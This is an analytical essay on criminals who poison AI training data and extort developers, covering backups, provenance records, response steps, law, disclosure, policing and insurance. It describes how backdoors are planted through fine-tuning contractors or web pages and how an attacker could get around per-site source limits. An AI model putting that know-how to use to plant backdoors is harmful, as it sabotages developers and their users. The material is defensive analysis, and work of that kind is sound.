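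Each firm's backups also protect other firms by reducing what criminals can earn, but firms ignore this benefit when they set their budgets. Laszka and colleagues simulated 100 identical organisations. When backups were cheap, each organisation made enough of them to deter the criminal. At a moderate cost, the organisations would have been best off if together they had made enough backups to deter him, but acting separately they made too few and he attacked. They still made too few when they gave more weight to future losses, so procrastination was not the only cause.

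Good backups may lower the ransom without stopping victims from paying it. Yin, Sarabi and Liu, in *Deterrence, Backup, or Insurance*, modelled a criminal who knows how well the victim has prepared. When recovery was very expensive, the victim made no backups and paid the full value of its data. When recovery cost a moderate amount, the victim invested the most in backups but never used them, because the criminal set a ransom low enough to be worth paying. The victim tried recovery first only when it was cheap.

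*Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (Galinkin, 2021) recommends government incentives for off-site backups, and Cartwright and colleagues also suggest subsidies. Galinkin estimated that an attack cost about $4,200 and would stay profitable as long as more than about 2.5% to 4.6% of victims with encrypted data paid. Even the share of Coveware's clients who paid over data theft alone, 15%, would be well above that.

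Subsidies for AI developers would do the most good at companies that publish open models. One publisher's records could help hundreds of small firms answer a threat, but the publisher gets only part of the benefit. Without such help, better preparation at frontier laboratories might lead criminals to target small firms instead. In Laszka and colleagues' simulations, when one group of organisations had more to lose, the criminal concentrated on that group and attacked the other less.

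### Snapshots, records of origin and limits on sources

The equivalent of a backup for training data is a dated, read-only copy of everything the developer trained on. Web pages change and disappear, so a developer without a copy may be unable to check a claim about what a page once contained. Storing a dataset of 11 trillion tokens, which is about 44 terabytes at four bytes per token, would cost only $880 a month at $20 per terabyte.

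Storing checkpoints is also cheap compared with retraining. At 16 bytes per parameter, storing 20 checkpoints would cost about $50 a month for a model with 8 billion parameters and about $6,400 a month for one with a trillion. The developer should keep one set inaccessible from the training machines, because ransomware such as ENCFORGE targets checkpoints and datasets.

Checkpoints help much less if the poison is scattered through web data. The developer then needs a record of where each document came from, when it arrived, who supplied or wrote it, and when the model trained on it. With that record, it can remove everything from a suspected source without reading the rest of the data.

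A developer can also limit how much any one source contributes. In the experiment where 90 of 4,500 fine-tuning examples planted a backdoor, a gang would have needed to place at least five people among the contractors if each contractor could supply no more than 22 examples.

Such limits work less well on the open web. If a developer accepted only ten documents from each website, an attacker who needed 250 would have to use 25 sites, but domain names often cost only about $10 a year. The developer could make this harder by accepting only sites that are several years old. The attacker could still post comments on other people's older sites, as Graf and colleagues envisaged, so the developer would need to remove comments or limit them separately.

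A developer should also look for similar text on different sites. Zhang and colleagues report that website owners who join Poison Fountain forward crawlers' requests to a single service, which generates the poisoned text. The service's operator announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026, and each took effect without any action by the website owners. A limit per website would treat all these sites as independent sources.

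None of this deters a criminal who doesn't know about it, so developers should announce that they keep snapshots and records of where their data came from. They can still keep the details of their filters secret.

### What to do when a demand arrives

A developer that receives a demand should first preserve the evidence. It should save the original message with its technical headers and any payment address, and suspend the automatic deletion of logs, old data and checkpoints. It should also copy any web pages the sender names before he can remove them.

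It should then tell the police, preferably the same day and without waiting to find out whether the threat is real. The police may have seen the same wording or payment address in other demands, which would suggest a mass bluff like the Armada Collective's.

Next, a small technical team should test the claim, beginning with the old checkpoints. If the sender gave no trigger, the team can search the data for any other details he provided and run a scanner. The company should limit this work, or a bluffer could waste weeks of its researchers' time with a single email.

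Once the developer has something specific, such as a working trigger or a list of suspicious pages, it should privately warn other developers so they can search their own data for it while the investigation continues. The warning should state how certain the developer is, because a bluffer could otherwise name honest websites and cause several companies to discard good data. Publishing a working trigger straight away would be dangerous if other people run copies of the model.

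Finally, the developer has to decide what to tell customers and the public. It should warn customers quickly if the backdoor could harm them or if they can protect themselves, for example by blocking a phrase. Its lawyers need to join the investigation on the first day because a legal deadline may arrive before the tests finish.

### Is it a crime to poison data?

Demanding money under a threat of sabotage is a crime in both the United States and Britain. Publishing poisoned text may not be.

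The U.S. Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (*Title 18, § 1030*) makes it a crime to threaten to damage a computer in order to extort money, with a maximum sentence of five years for a first offence. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *15.31 Threatening to Damage a Computer*, requires proof that the defendant sent the message across state or national borders and intended to extort something of value. The statute doesn't require the defendant to be able to carry out the threat, so a bluff about future poisoning could qualify.

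The Act also covers demands over existing damage, but only if somebody caused the damage to facilitate the extortion. This fits a criminal who poisons data to sell the trigger, but it is a poor fit for someone who finds another person's backdoor, or for an activist who poisons data and only later thinks of asking for money. A bluffer who claims to have already poisoned a model has caused no damage. In these cases, prosecutors might have to rely on general laws against fraud and extortion.

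England and Wales have a broader offence, blackmail, under section 21 of the Theft Act 1968. It covers any unwarranted demand with menaces, made for gain or to cause a loss, and the maximum sentence is 14 years. The person making the demand needn't be the one who would carry out the threat, so the offence could cover a demand over a backdoor that someone else planted.

The Criminal Justice Act 1993 treats a demand sent from abroad to a place in England or Wales as a communication there. This counters a defence argument, recorded in the National Archives' *Pogmore, R. v*, that English courts had no jurisdiction over a blackmail email from abroad because the crime was complete when the defendant sent it.

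It is less clear whether putting poisoned text on one's own website is a crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also punishes anyone who knowingly transmits information or code and thereby intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. Damage includes any impairment to the integrity of data or a program. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) concludes that poisoning a model through its users' feedback probably breaks this rule.

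Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, are less certain. They imagine a lender that asks internet users to rate how risky various activities are. Some teenagers submit thousands of pictures of skateboarding, rated as cautious behaviour, and one of them, whose social media page is full of skateboarding, then gets a loan and defaults. A prosecutor could say that they had planted a hidden fault in the model, but the teenagers could reply that they had only used the system as the lender designed it. In a real case, a court refused to treat a gambler as a hacker for exploiting a faulty poker machine by pressing its buttons in a particular order.

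Neither paper covers someone who publishes text on his own site and waits for a crawler to collect it. The nearest example in Calo and colleagues' article is a man who defaces a stop sign so that driverless cars misread it. They think it would be a stretch to call this a transmission to the car. A website does transmit its pages to a crawler, but only because the crawler requests them. The publisher could argue that the developer had authorised the transfer, especially if the crawler had ignored an instruction to stay out.

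Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* provides for up to ten years in prison for an unauthorised act intended to impair a program or the reliability of data. The offender need not target a particular computer, so the Act could apply to poison left for any crawler to find. In 2006 an English court held that a company's consent to receive emails didn't extend to the roughly five million that a teenager sent to disrupt its systems. A prosecutor could similarly argue that a developer who collects web pages doesn't consent to sabotage.

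Stuff's *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026) also describes the legal position of individuals who poison data as unclear. A ransom note would strengthen the case against a publisher of poisoned data because it would be evidence of intent to cause damage.

A new law against all data poisoning would remove the uncertainty, but it might also apply to artists who alter their own images to protect them from AI companies. In the online communities that Zhang and colleagues studied, most actions against AI targeted training data, mainly through such alterations to images. Only 4.6% of all actions involved data poisoning. Basing the offence on the demand for money, as with a payment ban, would exclude these artists.

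Unclear laws can also discourage honest people from looking for backdoors. Calo and colleagues point out that the US Act has no exception for security research. Siva Kumar and colleagues argue that strict terms of service mostly deter researchers, since criminals ignore the terms.

### Would compulsory disclosure help?

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that leads to severe harm, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure, so neither a ransom demand nor a dormant backdoor would normally count. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models also commit to making an initial report within five days if a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach.

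US securities rules may require disclosure before anyone suffers physical harm. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning roughly that a reasonable investor would consider it important. This matters for Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026. A confirmed backdoor in its main product could be material even if the ransom were tiny, whereas a demand it had shown to be a bluff rarely would be. But the rule covers unauthorised events on a company's own systems, and it is unclear whether this includes poisoned text that its crawler collected from a public page.

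Compulsory disclosure can help victims because the extortionist can no longer charge for keeping the poisoning secret. Suppose $500,000 of a developer's $2 million loss is the cost of repairs and the rest is sales it would lose if customers found out. If the developer has to tell customers anyway, paying can save it only the $500,000. Under the earlier assumptions, the most it would pay falls from $21,000 to about $5,300.

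A duty to announce every demand would encourage extortion, since any bluffer could force a company into a damaging announcement by sending an email. A developer that illegally conceals an incident gives the criminal something else to threaten it with. In November 2023, the ransomware group BlackCat reported one of its own victims, the software company MeridianLink, to the US securities regulator for failing to disclose the attack, though the four-day disclosure rule hadn't yet taken effect.

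Governments could avoid most of these problems by requiring developers to publicly disclose only confirmed poison that could harm users or investors. Developers could report unproven demands to the authorities in confidence.

A criminal could also bet against the shares of a publicly traded developer and then announce that he had poisoned its model. The bet would make his threat to reveal the poisoning more believable, since he would profit from carrying it out. In 2021 the ransomware group DarkSide offered to tip off traders before it named its victims. But brokers keep records of such trades, and an unproven claim might not move the share price.

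### What police achieved against LockBit

The operation against LockBit in February 2024 weakened the group but did not end it. Police from several countries seized its servers and obtained more than 1,000 decryption keys. LockBit had a new website running within a week. But in May the National Crime Agency reported that the group's average monthly attacks in the UK had fallen by 73% and that the number of hackers actively using its software had dropped from 194 to 69. The agency also named its alleged leader, Dmitry Khoroshev, and governments imposed sanctions on him, which made paying the group legally risky. Russia doesn't extradite its citizens, however, and LockBit released a new version of its software in September 2025.

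Police action probably contributed to the fall in ransomware payments after 2023, though victims also became less willing to pay. But police action can also provoke criminals. After the FBI disrupted BlackCat in December 2023, the group lifted its restrictions on attacking hospitals, and the attack on Change Healthcare followed two months later.

A lone poisoner would be a harder target for police than LockBit because he would have no affiliates to inform on him and would need few servers. But he would still have to register domain names or create accounts to publish his documents, and then collect the money. If police seized his notes, they could give his triggers to every affected developer, much as they gave LockBit's keys to its victims.

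Even a modest increase in arrests could deter some extortionists. In the earlier pricing example, raising the chance of capture from 1% to 5% tripled the loss a developer had to face before the crime was worth attempting. But more arrests would do little to deter someone who believes his own government will protect him.

### Insurance can reduce spending on backups

Yin and colleagues also modelled a firm that buys insurance against ransomware. The insured firm spent less on security, as economists would expect, but it cut backups much more than attack prevention. In the simulations, it almost stopped making backups, even though the insurer covered nearly all the cost of security through a lower premium. The criminal earned more as a result.

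An insurer could refuse to cover developers that don't keep snapshots and tested checkpoints. It could check for these before an attack, but it would have trouble judging whether a filter stops poisoned data.

Insurance could reduce the incentive for extortion if it covered only the cost of repairs. Galinkin argues that insurance does nothing to reduce the incentive for ransomware, because the criminals still get paid. If an insurer agreed to cover 80% of a $2 million repair loss, the developer would lose only $400,000, and the most it would pay an extortionist would fall from $21,000 to about $4,200. The insurer would then be tempted to pay the ransom itself to avoid a $1.6 million claim, so the policy should forbid the insurer from paying ransoms.

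The developer should also keep the terms of its policy from its negotiators, since a corrupt one like Angelo Martino could pass them to the criminal.

### How developers share warnings

Developers already have some channels for sharing information about threats. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems with a new version in July 2026, includes data poisoning. It labels techniques as feasible, demonstrated or already used by real attackers. This helps developers plan their defences, but the catalogue would be too slow for warning others about a particular trigger. Organisations can also share anonymised reports of AI incidents through a programme run by MITRE.

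Frontier laboratories have a more direct channel. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. They could use this agreement to pass on demands and any evidence sent with them, preferably within hours. Members that had received the same demand would then quickly see that the sender was approaching them all.

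Small firms and data suppliers have the most to gain from a warning, but most of them are outside this group. The publisher of an open model could pass warnings to the firms that use it, but it often doesn't know who they are, because anyone can download the model without registering. It could offer a mailing list for security alerts and publish a tool that checks for known triggers. Data suppliers would need a way to report a demand anonymously, since some of their largest customers belong to the group.
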